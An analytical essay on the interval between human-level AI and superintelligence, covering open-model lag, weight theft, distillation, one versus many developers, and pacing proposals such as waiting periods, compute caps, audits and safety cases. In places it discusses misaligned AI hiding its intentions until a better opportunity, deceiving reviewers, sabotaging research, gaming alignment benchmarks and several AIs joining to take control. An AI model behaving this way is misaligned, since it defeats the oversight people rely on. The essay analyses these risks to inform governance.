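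The gap between open and closed models is somewhat larger for hacking. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI institute put it at four to seven months in August. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a figure of six to seven months and listed GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as the most capable open model. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to keep trailing closed ones, but warns that a single number doesn't show which abilities they have matched.

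A longer interval gives people more time to run open-weight human-level AI before superintelligence arrives. Suppose an open-weight model matches the first human-level AI six months after it appears. If the interval is three months, superintelligence arrives before anyone can download human-level AI. If it is two years, anyone with the hardware can run the open-weight model for 18 months, and if it is five years, for four and a half years.

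The developer can't recall downloaded copies, monitor them or force people to install a fix. Semafor points out that users can also remove the guardrails. If researchers found a serious alignment fault a year into the interval, developers of closed models could retrain or withdraw them within months, while copies of an open model with the same fault might keep running for years. However, running a few copies on rented chips is much less dangerous than running a million in a data centre, and developers might stop publishing weights as models become more dangerous. The lag could also grow if AI speeds up research more at the leading developers than at their followers.

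A longer interval also gives thieves more time to steal a model's secret weights. If they have a 3% chance of succeeding each month, the chance of a theft is 17% over six months, 52% over two years and 84% over five. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against attacks by other countries. Christiano says intruders have already reached the systems of two leading developers.

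Rivals can benefit from a better model without stealing its weights by training their own models on its outputs, a method called distillation. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers are four to eight months behind American ones, but that much of their progress comes from distillation and from algorithms discovered in the United States. It thinks they would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped.

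### Cheaper training and less careful developers

Even without copying, more organisations could build human-level AI as training gets cheaper. If the efficiency of AI algorithms keeps tripling every year, a model that costs $1 billion to train at the start of the interval would cost about $110 million after two years and $4 million after five, even if chip prices don't fall. The number of organisations that can afford it would grow from a handful of companies and governments to thousands, and some of them would probably have no safety team. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which people could run superintelligence on consumer hardware, and governments could no longer control it.

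Newcomers can raise the risk without being reckless. Binder points out that someone who feels threatened can rationally accept a larger gamble than is good for humanity. Suppose safety work reduces the step risk by 10% a year. If the only downside of waiting is a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction from other causes, people should wait until the step risk falls to about 1%. A government that believes waiting carries a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would go ahead at about 9%.

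Publishing a safety method could therefore sometimes backfire. If the method lowers the step risk from 15% to 5%, it might persuade the threatened government to build superintelligence immediately, when humanity would do better to wait. The method still helps if that government would have gone ahead anyway. A longer interval gives more countries and companies time to get far enough to face this choice.

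### Caution can fade

People tend to relax when a danger they have heard about doesn't materialise. NASA kept launching space shuttles after engineers found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Because no disaster followed, managers came to treat the damage as acceptable, until a seal failed in 1986 and the crew of *Challenger* died.

A gradual takeoff could encourage the same mistake. A developer that makes each model slightly more capable, and gives it slightly more freedom, may never reach a point where the next step looks much riskier than the last. Reviewers who find no serious fault in 500 pieces of AI work are likely to read the next one less carefully. If one result in 10,000 contains a deliberate deception, they may have stopped checking by the time it appears.

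Years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the hazard is equally likely to be 0.5% a month or zero. After two years without a catastrophe, she should still think there is a 47% chance that it is 0.5%, because even at that rate there is an 89% chance of no catastrophe in two years. Those years also provide almost no evidence about the step risk from superintelligence, because nobody has taken that step yet.

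Warnings can also lose credibility. Bostrom notes that if calls for a pause are ignored and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop believing the people who made them. A pause that comes too early could have the same effect, because people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, but OpenAI paused part of its training after the Hugging Face incident. People seem to become much more cautious after incidents they can see, so a long interval with occasional harmless failures might keep them careful. A long interval is more dangerous if misaligned systems behave well during it because they are waiting for a better opportunity.

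### Defences and institutions spread too

A longer interval also helps the people trying to reduce the hazard. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months in hacking, defenders have that long to find and fix weaknesses with the better models before attackers can download comparable ones. Well-aligned AI systems could watch for rogue copies, and insurers, courts and regulators could learn which uses are too risky. If safety methods become cheap and standard, even careless developers may adopt them.

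Security could also improve. In the theft example, suppose a developer spends the first six months strengthening its defences, after which the monthly chance of theft falls from 3% to 0.3%. The chance of a theft over two years then falls from 52% to 21%. The AI Futures Project suggests that American developers could end up with a larger lead over China if they slowed down and used the time to protect their models, because racing ahead with weak security might let China obtain superhuman AI almost immediately.

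This reply is convincing for dangers that people can recognise and guard against without everyone's cooperation, such as known weaknesses in software. A six-month head start is less useful to an electricity company that takes two years to replace its control systems. Defences are also weaker against faults that nobody has discovered. Defenders also cannot rely on every well-aligned AI to stop misaligned ones, because a system that respects people's freedom might not prevent them from building something dangerous.

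Developers and governments could collect evidence on which effect is larger. They could measure how many unauthorised actions AI agents take per million hours of work, then multiply that rate by the total hours worked. If the rate halves each year while the amount of work grows fourfold, the total still doubles. They would also have to weight the actions by potential harm, since one attempt to copy a model's weights may matter more than a thousand cases of cheating on a test. A falling total would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the most dangerous systems might also be the best at avoiding detection.

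## Whether one developer or many reach superintelligence

A longer interval also gives more developers time to reach superintelligence. Whether they do depends partly on the leading developer's *lead*, which is how many months it is ahead of the next one. If the lead is longer than the interval, the first developer reaches superintelligence before the second builds early transformative AI. Otherwise, their takeoffs overlap. The outcome is *unipolar* if one actor ends up with the most capable AI and *multipolar* if several do.

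Suppose three American companies are one month apart, the best Chinese developer is seven months behind the leader, and all four improve along the same path at the same speed.

| Interval | Developers in takeoff when the first one finishes |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | None, because the others have not started |
| Three months | Two American companies, with one and two months to go |
| One year | Two American companies and the Chinese developer, which has seven months to go |

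A three-month interval between human-level AI and superintelligence would decide which country gets there first, but not which company. A company that has reached human-level AI may still never reach superintelligence, because the first developer to do so could use its system to break into rivals' data centres or persuade a government to shut them down. Its chances of success depend on how much more capable its system has become in a few months.

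### How a few months become a decisive advantage

If capability grows tenfold every D months, a developer that is L months ahead has 10^(L/D) times the capability of its rival. The same lead in months therefore becomes a much larger advantage when progress speeds up:

| Time for a tenfold gain | Three-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.8 times | 3.8 times |
| 3 months | 10 times | 215 times |
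| 1 month | 1,000 times | 10 million times |

The first row is close to the recent growth of effective compute. At that pace, rivals a few months apart have broadly similar models. For example, Epoch AI compares the average gap between open-weight and closed models in 2026, which was four months, to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In the last row, the second developer is no further behind in months, but its models may be useless against the leader's. (Effective compute is only a rough guide to power, so the real advantage could be smaller or larger.)

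Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as an advantage large enough to let one actor take complete control of the world. He argued that a fast takeoff is likely to give one project such an advantage. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish it before any other begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects can go through it at the same time, with none ever far ahead. He thought either outcome was possible in a takeoff of intermediate length.

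Bostrom's argument depends on how far apart rivals usually are. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, even with spies inside the Manhattan Project. A takeoff of a few weeks would easily finish within a lead that long. But most current forecasts of the time between human-level AI and superintelligence fall in the middle range, where his argument doesn't settle whether one developer or many would reach superintelligence.

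### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff, and put the chance at 30% or more. He started from Christiano's expectation that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He thought that since the Industrial Revolution, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At the speed Christiano expects, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology, and Kokotajlo thought a company could maintain one for a few years by keeping its discoveries secret.

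Kokotajlo later withdrew the last step in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, writing that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company has 300 secret ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals discover 100 ideas a month, the company is three months ahead. If the rivals speed up to 1,000 a month, the same 300 ideas put it only nine days ahead.

How the lead changes therefore depends on where the leader gets its new ideas. Kokotajlo compares projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, which helps its rivals equally, its lead in time shrinks dramatically. The table above shows how large the advantage could become if no ideas leak.

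The correction weakens Kokotajlo's argument but doesn't overturn its conclusion. He still thinks one company would probably have enough if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. That condition looks easier to meet in 2026 than it did when he wrote, because a few companies' AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. The companies also guard the results. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment.

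Christiano accepted that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight its government if it could use advanced AI to take control of the government through lobbying and activism. He usually imagines that the company's AI systems have already taken control of the company. On this view, a misaligned AI needs a decisive advantage only over the people who could stop it, including some who work at the company.

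### An economic route to dominance

A lead might also grow through trade and investment, with no conquest and no sudden jump in capability. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the policy research organisation RAND, modelled two competing economies, a leader and a follower. The model tracks how far apart they are in the quality of their AI (x), how widely they use it (z) and how much hardware they have (h). If hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has ended, the first two gaps change according to

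dx/dt = ax + bz

dz/dt = cx + dz

Here a and d are negative if the gaps tend to close by themselves, as they do when the follower can copy the leader. But a can be positive if better AI helps build still better AI. b measures how much the leader learns from using its AI widely, and c measures how much improving the AI increases its use.

When a and d are both negative, the leader still pulls away if bc is greater than ad. Suppose a and d are both −0.2, so each gap would halve in about three and a half years if nothing else affected it. If b and c are both 0.1, bc is 0.01 and ad is 0.04, so the follower catches up. If b and c are both 0.3, bc is 0.09 and the gaps keep growing. Sytsma calls a self-reinforcing lead like this a *decisive economic advantage*. A shortage of chips slows the leader, but the leader can still pull away if it spends its extra income on hardware faster than the follower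 can.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations in which the head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. When investment responded quickly to opportunities, this happened in 46% of simulations with a three-month head start and 62% of those with a 24-month one. The two economies converged in around 20% of simulations, however long the head start was.

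These percentages depend on the range of values Sytsma chose for *a*, so they aren't probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which made AI progress self-reinforcing in about five-eighths of the simulations, and those simulations produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The model also assumes that AI is reliable and aligned. Even with self-reinforcing progress, the hundredfold gap took about ten years to appear on average, much longer than most forecasts of the time between human-level AI and superintelligence.

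The model is still useful for a long interval because it shows that several developers who start close together may not stay close. It also suggests that a follower has to act early. Sytsma tested a strong package of measures, including restrictions on advanced chips, that began once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The package prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12% of cases with it.

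### What closes a lead

Published research, spying and staff who change jobs have often helped followers catch up. These channels depend on people, so they may not speed up when AI research does. If progress becomes ten times as fast, a researcher who joins a rival two months after leaving the leading company will have missed what used to be 20 months of progress. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review argued that secrets would therefore be easier to keep during takeoff than in earlier technological revolutions. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help a leader, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the tendency of leads to shrink.

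Channels that copy a finished model work much faster. Stealing the leader's weights closes the whole gap at once, and distillation closes part of it for as long as the leader sells access to its models. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's AI capabilities into those it develops itself and those it gets from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, researchers who return home, and the help that American models give to Chinese developers. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it probably matters a lot and is relatively fixable.

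US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but how much this explains China's progress is disputed. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts don't think it is the only explanation, and points to Chinese developers' efficiency.

A leader could stop most distillation by keeping its best models to itself. It would lose revenue, and Kokotajlo notes that projects that sell their innovations might overtake it. But a known leader can attract staff and investors more easily, and can lobby for rules that make it harder for newcomers to compete.

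Sharing agreements can raise or lower the number of developers that reach superintelligence. If the leader gives its rivals access to its methods, the gap closes and more developers get there at about the same time, but if the rivals join the leader's project instead, only one does. OpenAI promised something like the second arrangement in its 2018 charter, which said the company would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and start helping it.

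### Current leads between countries and companies

Most estimates put Chinese models between a few months and a year behind American ones. Epoch AI found that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

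Some observers think the gap between American and Chinese AI has nearly disappeared. Stanford University's AI Index found that it had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). That lead is a difference in scores, which can't be converted directly into months. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which outscored Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. This led Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute to write that China had caught up, as reported in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

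In government tests of hacking ability, however, Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent frontier models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. A model trained on another model's answers could plausibly do well on familiar benchmarks but worse on unfamiliar tasks. But the gap in hacking ability is narrowing too. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimates open models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

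The trend could still reverse. Ahmed (2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*) warns that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. About seven months still seems a reasonable central estimate of the lag on difficult new tasks, though not on benchmark scores.

The leading American companies are much closer to each other. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in October, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53 on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did better. However, models with the same score can perform very differently on real work, as Epoch's November trial showed, and public scores exclude unreleased models.

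China also has many more developers near the frontier. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. If the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence outlasts the American lead, the number of developers in takeoff might rise from about three to ten or more within a few months.

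### Which lead to compare with the interval

Published estimates of a follower's lag usually measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. The pseudonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. To predict whether a second developer will start its takeoff before the first finishes, we need to know the forward-looking gap when the first builds early transformative AI.

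When the leader speeds up, the time since it passed the follower's current level can be very different from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Suppose a follower is seven months behind, and the leader then doubles its pace while the follower doesn't. After a year, the leader has made 24 months of ordinary progress and the follower 12, so the gap has grown from 7 months of ordinary progress to 19. The leader passed the follower's current level nine and a half months ago, but the follower will need 19 months to reach the leader's.

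METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, so this case is more than hypothetical. CFR also suggests that the American lead may be widening because American companies are using AI to speed up development. If so, China would need longer to catch up than the seven months given in a published figure. It would need less time if Chinese developers automated their own research just as quickly or stole a leading model.

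Forecasts of the interval still vary too much to show whether a Chinese developer would start its takeoff before an American developer finished. The takeoffs of two or three American companies would probably overlap unless the interval lasted only weeks.

### One failure or several chances to fail

A developer with a long lead can slow down and work on safety, because nobody is about to overtake it. But if its superintelligence is misaligned, nobody else has a system that could stop it. Several developers might be able to check each other, though each has less time to be careful.

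Suppose each developer has a 20% chance of building a misaligned superintelligence. With a single developer, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. With three, it depends on whether one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe or whether two well-aligned ones can stop it:

| Each developer's chance of failure | If one misaligned system is enough | If two aligned systems can stop it |
|---|---|---|
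| 20% | 49% | 10% |
| 30%, because they are racing | 66% | 22% |

If the checks work, three developers halve the risk compared with one, as long as each remains as careful as the single developer. The benefit disappears once racing raises each developer's chance of failure to about 29%. If the checks don't work, three developers are much more dangerous than one even without a race.

The calculation treats the failures as independent, which probably overstates how well the systems would check each other. Developers use similar methods, hire from the same pool of people and sometimes train on the outputs of each other's models. If the same fault made all three systems misaligned, no aligned system would be left to stop them. Misaligned systems from different companies might also cooperate. Kokotajlo thinks it plausible that powerful AI systems would at some point join forces to take control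 from humans.

If one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the least careful developer determines most of the risk. Suppose two developers each have a 5% chance of failure and a third has a 40% chance. The chance that at least one fails is 46%. If the two careful developers halve their own risks, this falls only to 43%, but if the careless one halves its risk, it falls to 28%. Safety methods cheap enough for a reluctant company to adopt could reduce the total risk more than better but expensive methods that only careful companies would use.

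The number of developers also affects when the risk is greatest. With a single leader, the hazard rises sharply once, when that developer reaches superintelligence. With the four developers in the opening example and a one-year interval, superintelligences would appear after 12, 13, 14 and 19 months if nobody interfered. The hazard would then stay high for at least seven months.

Competition can also move some of the danger into the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence. A company with a one-month lead has a strong reason to skip a two-month investigation of its human-level systems, while people can still understand the findings. A misaligned system might also try to seize power sooner if it expected a rival's AI to overtake it.

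The most dangerous case may be one in which the first developer's lead is slightly shorter than the interval. Suppose the interval is three months, the lead is one month, and capability is growing tenfold every month by the end. The first developer is under pressure to keep going because it can't pause for long without losing its lead. But when it reaches superintelligence, its nearest rival will have only a tenth of its capability and may be too weak to intervene if something goes wrong. Gaps of a few weeks between American companies and an interval of a few months would produce roughly this situation.

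## Ways to lengthen the interval and the delay each buys

A developer only weeks ahead of its rivals has little reason to slow down alone, so most plans to lengthen the interval depend on rules for all the leading companies. Supporters use the term *pacing* for deliberately slowing frontier AI progress without stopping it. In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the AI Futures Project, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

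A measure lengthens the interval only if it delays superintelligence more than it delays human-level AI. The most useful estimates below are therefore those that give separate delays for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

| Measure | Estimated delay | Main ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| New models wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next | SAR about 2 months, TED-AI about 3.5 to 5 months | Call capability research safety research |
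| New models wait 14 days | SAR about 2 weeks, TED-AI about 4 weeks | The same |
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days | Keep improving the methods in the meantime |
| Capability research gets at most 15% of computing power | About a year | Use chips elsewhere, or mislabel the work |
| Research gets a tenth of its computing power | The rest of takeoff lasts about six times as long | The same |
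| Developers must meet a safety or capability test | Depends on where the limit is and who judges | Win over the judges, or game the measure |

All the numbers come from the AI Futures Project or from versions of its model, which badly underestimated how fast AI would speed up research in 2026. The numbers are more useful for comparing measures than for planning around specific dates.

### Amodei's two plans

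In September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, as banks do with some of their supervisors. Anthropic took this step without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Governments would help, because some of these agreements are legally difficult. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

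In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under it, the government could block a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes provisions that states could pass stricter laws in most areas and that a company that complied with the federal law could still be liable for harm.

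The speed limit would slow the loop every time, whereas assessments, tests and evaluators slow it only when they find a problem and someone acts on it.

### Waiting periods for new models

Amodei's proposed speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has started with a 14-day trial. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the gap between the trial and the proposal is a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep releasing important models.

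A waiting period sets a minimum generation time, which Ord showed is enough to rule out infinite growth in finite time. If model A helps to build B, B can't help to build C until its wait is over. A 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year and a 14-day wait at most 26, so takeoff could still be very fast.

The delays in the table are estimates from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. His figures are medians from wide distributions. Subtracting the delay to SAR from the delay to TED-AI suggests that a 60-to-90-day wait would add roughly one and a half to three months between the two milestones, and a 14-day wait would add about two weeks.

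Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same organisation's takeoff model but measured the delay to superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with the best model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

How much less useful an older model is depends on the pace of progress. If the usefulness of a company's best model for research doubles every six months, a model 60 days older is about 80% as useful. If usefulness doubles every month, the older model is only a quarter as useful. A fixed wait therefore sets a developer back more as takeoff accelerates, which is why it delays TED-AI by more than it delays a SAR.

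Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, uses a simpler calculation. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, six 14-day waits add up to 84 days. He regards even this figure, more than twice Gould and Bostock's, as optimistic, because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits and he suspects that six generations may be a gross overestimate. He also objects that Amodei will adopt the longer wait only if competitors do. In his view, a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

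He is right that a 14-day wait gains very little. Even the 60-day wait is far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk. The trial may still be useful as practice, since a company that has run a short wait will know how to run a long one. Amodei calls the trial an experiment and may lengthen it.

In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a much longer wait: companies would use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research. This would lengthen takeoff and delay the point at which the AI doing the research is capable enough to sabotage it or to align its successor with itself. During a takeoff that would otherwise last less than a year, a nine-month-old model might well be no more than a good assistant.

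A rule that delays deployment must define when the delay starts. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes starting it when the developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. For a set number of days after that, the developer could use the model only for safety testing. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because more capable models have some faults that take longer to find, such as those that appear in swarms or on long tasks. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a harmful model that was already loose.

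A developer might try to avoid the wait by improving its model in steps too small to count as significant. annawang's version prevents this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait, so small gains add up. Deciding what counts as safety work is harder. A team that asks a new model to make safety experiments run faster may get code that makes all experiments run faster.

### A late start to pretraining

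Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may postpone it again if its security work isn't far enough along. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The number is so low because Anthropic's researchers can keep testing better training methods and improving their existing models while the run waits. The run then starts later but uses better methods, which makes up for most of the lost time.

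A measure can be useful for reasons besides delay. Amodei wrote that the postponement let Anthropic move more people to security and monitoring, who found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Six weeks is only enough time to start the security work that Christiano wants developers to do.

### Limits on computing power for research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In its example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capability research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, including safety. A 15% cap would reduce the capability share by a factor of about four, and the company could use the freed chips to serve customers and do safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would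 delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to prepare something more durable.

Larger cuts to a company's research computing power slow takeoff more, but by a smaller factor than the cut itself. In a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a tenfold cut, applied equally to experiments, AI researchers and training runs, slows the rest of takeoff about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Six months between human-level AI and superintelligence would become about three years, with an 80% interval of 21 months to four years. The slowdown is measured against a company whose computing power stays at its pre-cut level, and would be greater against one that keeps adding chips.

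The factor is below ten because the company keeps the models it has already trained, and its software goes on improving. Let E be capability, measured in effective compute, T the computation per year that goes into training, and S the efficiency of the software. Then

dE/dt = TS

and the pace of progress, in proportional terms, is TS/E. Right after the cut, T is a tenth of what it was while S and E are unchanged, so the pace drops tenfold. But S then grows faster than E, and the pace recovers until both grow at the same rate.

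From that point, the pace depends on how fast software improves. Suppose its growth rate is proportional to C^α/S^β, where C is the computing power for experiments, α is how strongly research responds to it, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If N is the final slowdown, two things contribute to it. The cut reduces research effort by a factor of 10^α. The company also needs better software to reach a given capability with a tenth of the hardware. Since TS/E has fallen by a factor of N and T by a factor of 10, S must be 10/N times as large at the same E, and that makes further ideas harder to find by a factor of (10/N)^β. So

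N = 10^α × (10/N)^β, which gives N = 10^((α+β)/(1+β))

If α is 0.55 and β is 1, values chosen here for illustration, N is about 6. Research effort falls to between a third and a quarter of its old level, and the company needs software about 1.7 times as good to reach each level of capability. If ideas hardly got harder to find, N would be 3.5, and if they got harder extremely quickly, N would approach 10.

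The model treats AI progress as one continuous training run. But developers sometimes start again from scratch, which would take far longer with a tenth of the chips, so the true slowdown may be more than sixfold.

Older evidence points the other way. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computation used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett doubts that caps on computing power alone would slow such innovation much. But he found that the computation needed for the more compute-intensive innovations doubles every year, so a cap would slow progress more now than when researchers made most of these discoveries.

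Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks recent events strengthen the case for limiting research computing power. In his formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. After he accounts for the extra chips that Anthropic probably gave its researchers, AI itself explains less than half of the company's acceleration. By the same formula, a tenfold cut in computing power for experiments would slow software progress 2.8-fold, even if the AI researchers kept all the computing power they run on.

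Governments could also slow the growth of computing power instead of cutting it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) concludes that if computing power grew half as fast, the length of tasks AI can complete would also grow half as fast. On METR's figures, that length would double every 262 days instead of every 131. But this result comes from a model that excludes a software intelligence explosion, and slower growth in computing power would do much less to stop one.

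### Checking what the chips are doing

To enforce a cap, someone has to know what each chip is doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could show this. The company would log every job with its owner, chips, code and data, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. The company would also describe about 30 projects outside capability research, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computing power they used.

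Dean and Larsen worry most that a company will use computing power outside its own records or label capability work as something else. Neither requires an explicit lie, since a manager can sincerely believe that a project to make models more reliable is safety work. They think that with extra auditing, the error could be as low as about 6%, even if a company tried hard to cheat. A company that hid 6% of its total computing power on top of a 15% cap would have 40% more for capability research than the rule allowed.

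Waiting periods have the same weakness, because an auditor who can't see all the chips can't tell whether a new model is sitting idle for its 60 days. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can get around almost any limit on research inputs by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. Some record of computing use therefore looks like a sensible first step whichever limit governments prefer.

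elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and consider the two close enough that political feasibility should decide. Ignoring politics, they would combine them. A cap slows progress immediately, while a waiting period has longer-term and structural benefits.

With a cap, a company also has to decide where to get computing power for safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the company can take it from customers or from capability research, and only the second choice delays new capabilities. Where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking computing power from customers early in takeoff lowers that chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered it by less than one additional percentage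 point.

This result holds for one limit on how much service customers may lose, in a model with rough inputs. It also assumes that researchers can turn extra chips into safety. If human reviewers are the bottleneck, as in the earlier example of AI alignment researchers, extra chips would improve safety less and extra time would become more useful.

### Safety cases

Another approach slows a developer only when its models look dangerous. To use a new model, the developer has to make a *safety case*, an argument that the model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the developer has to stop development until it answers them. In principle, this causes no delay when AI is safe and as much delay as necessary when it isn't.

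Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that this kind of pacing would work that way. His main worry about timing is that the company would slow down only when it was close to danger, and might be less able to slow down than it expected. By then, others would have reason to steal its methods even if it never used the dangerous model. Other companies and countries would also have less reason to believe a promise to stop later than a slowdown that requires a sacrifice now.

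Westover also thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) likewise writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control, and that when a model does well on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether its training simply taught it to game them. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, with a lot of money depending on their answer. Westover expects companies to continue dangerous work with the auditors' approval. He also mentions the opposite failure, in which auditors block progress for so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

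For now he would prefer blunter rules, such as a six-month wait or a cap on research computing power at 10% of its end-of-2026 level. Such rules waste time when models are safe, but they don't depend on a science that doesn't exist yet. The AI Futures Project's August plan treats a limit based on assessed risk as the best eventual system and the one that needs the most preparation.

### Limits on capability, and perplexity as a yardstick

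A limit on capability would avoid the argument about whether a model is safe. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They suggested perplexity, Pachocki's measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick.

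An auditor could calculate perplexity in the same way for every model from a fixed sample of text. The result is a single number, which developers would find harder to dispute than a safety case.

Kaplan, writing for Anthropic four days later, offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The first objection is serious, because a limit set at the level of GPT-4o would have allowed the much more capable o3. A developer might game the limit by making a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text without making it any worse at research.

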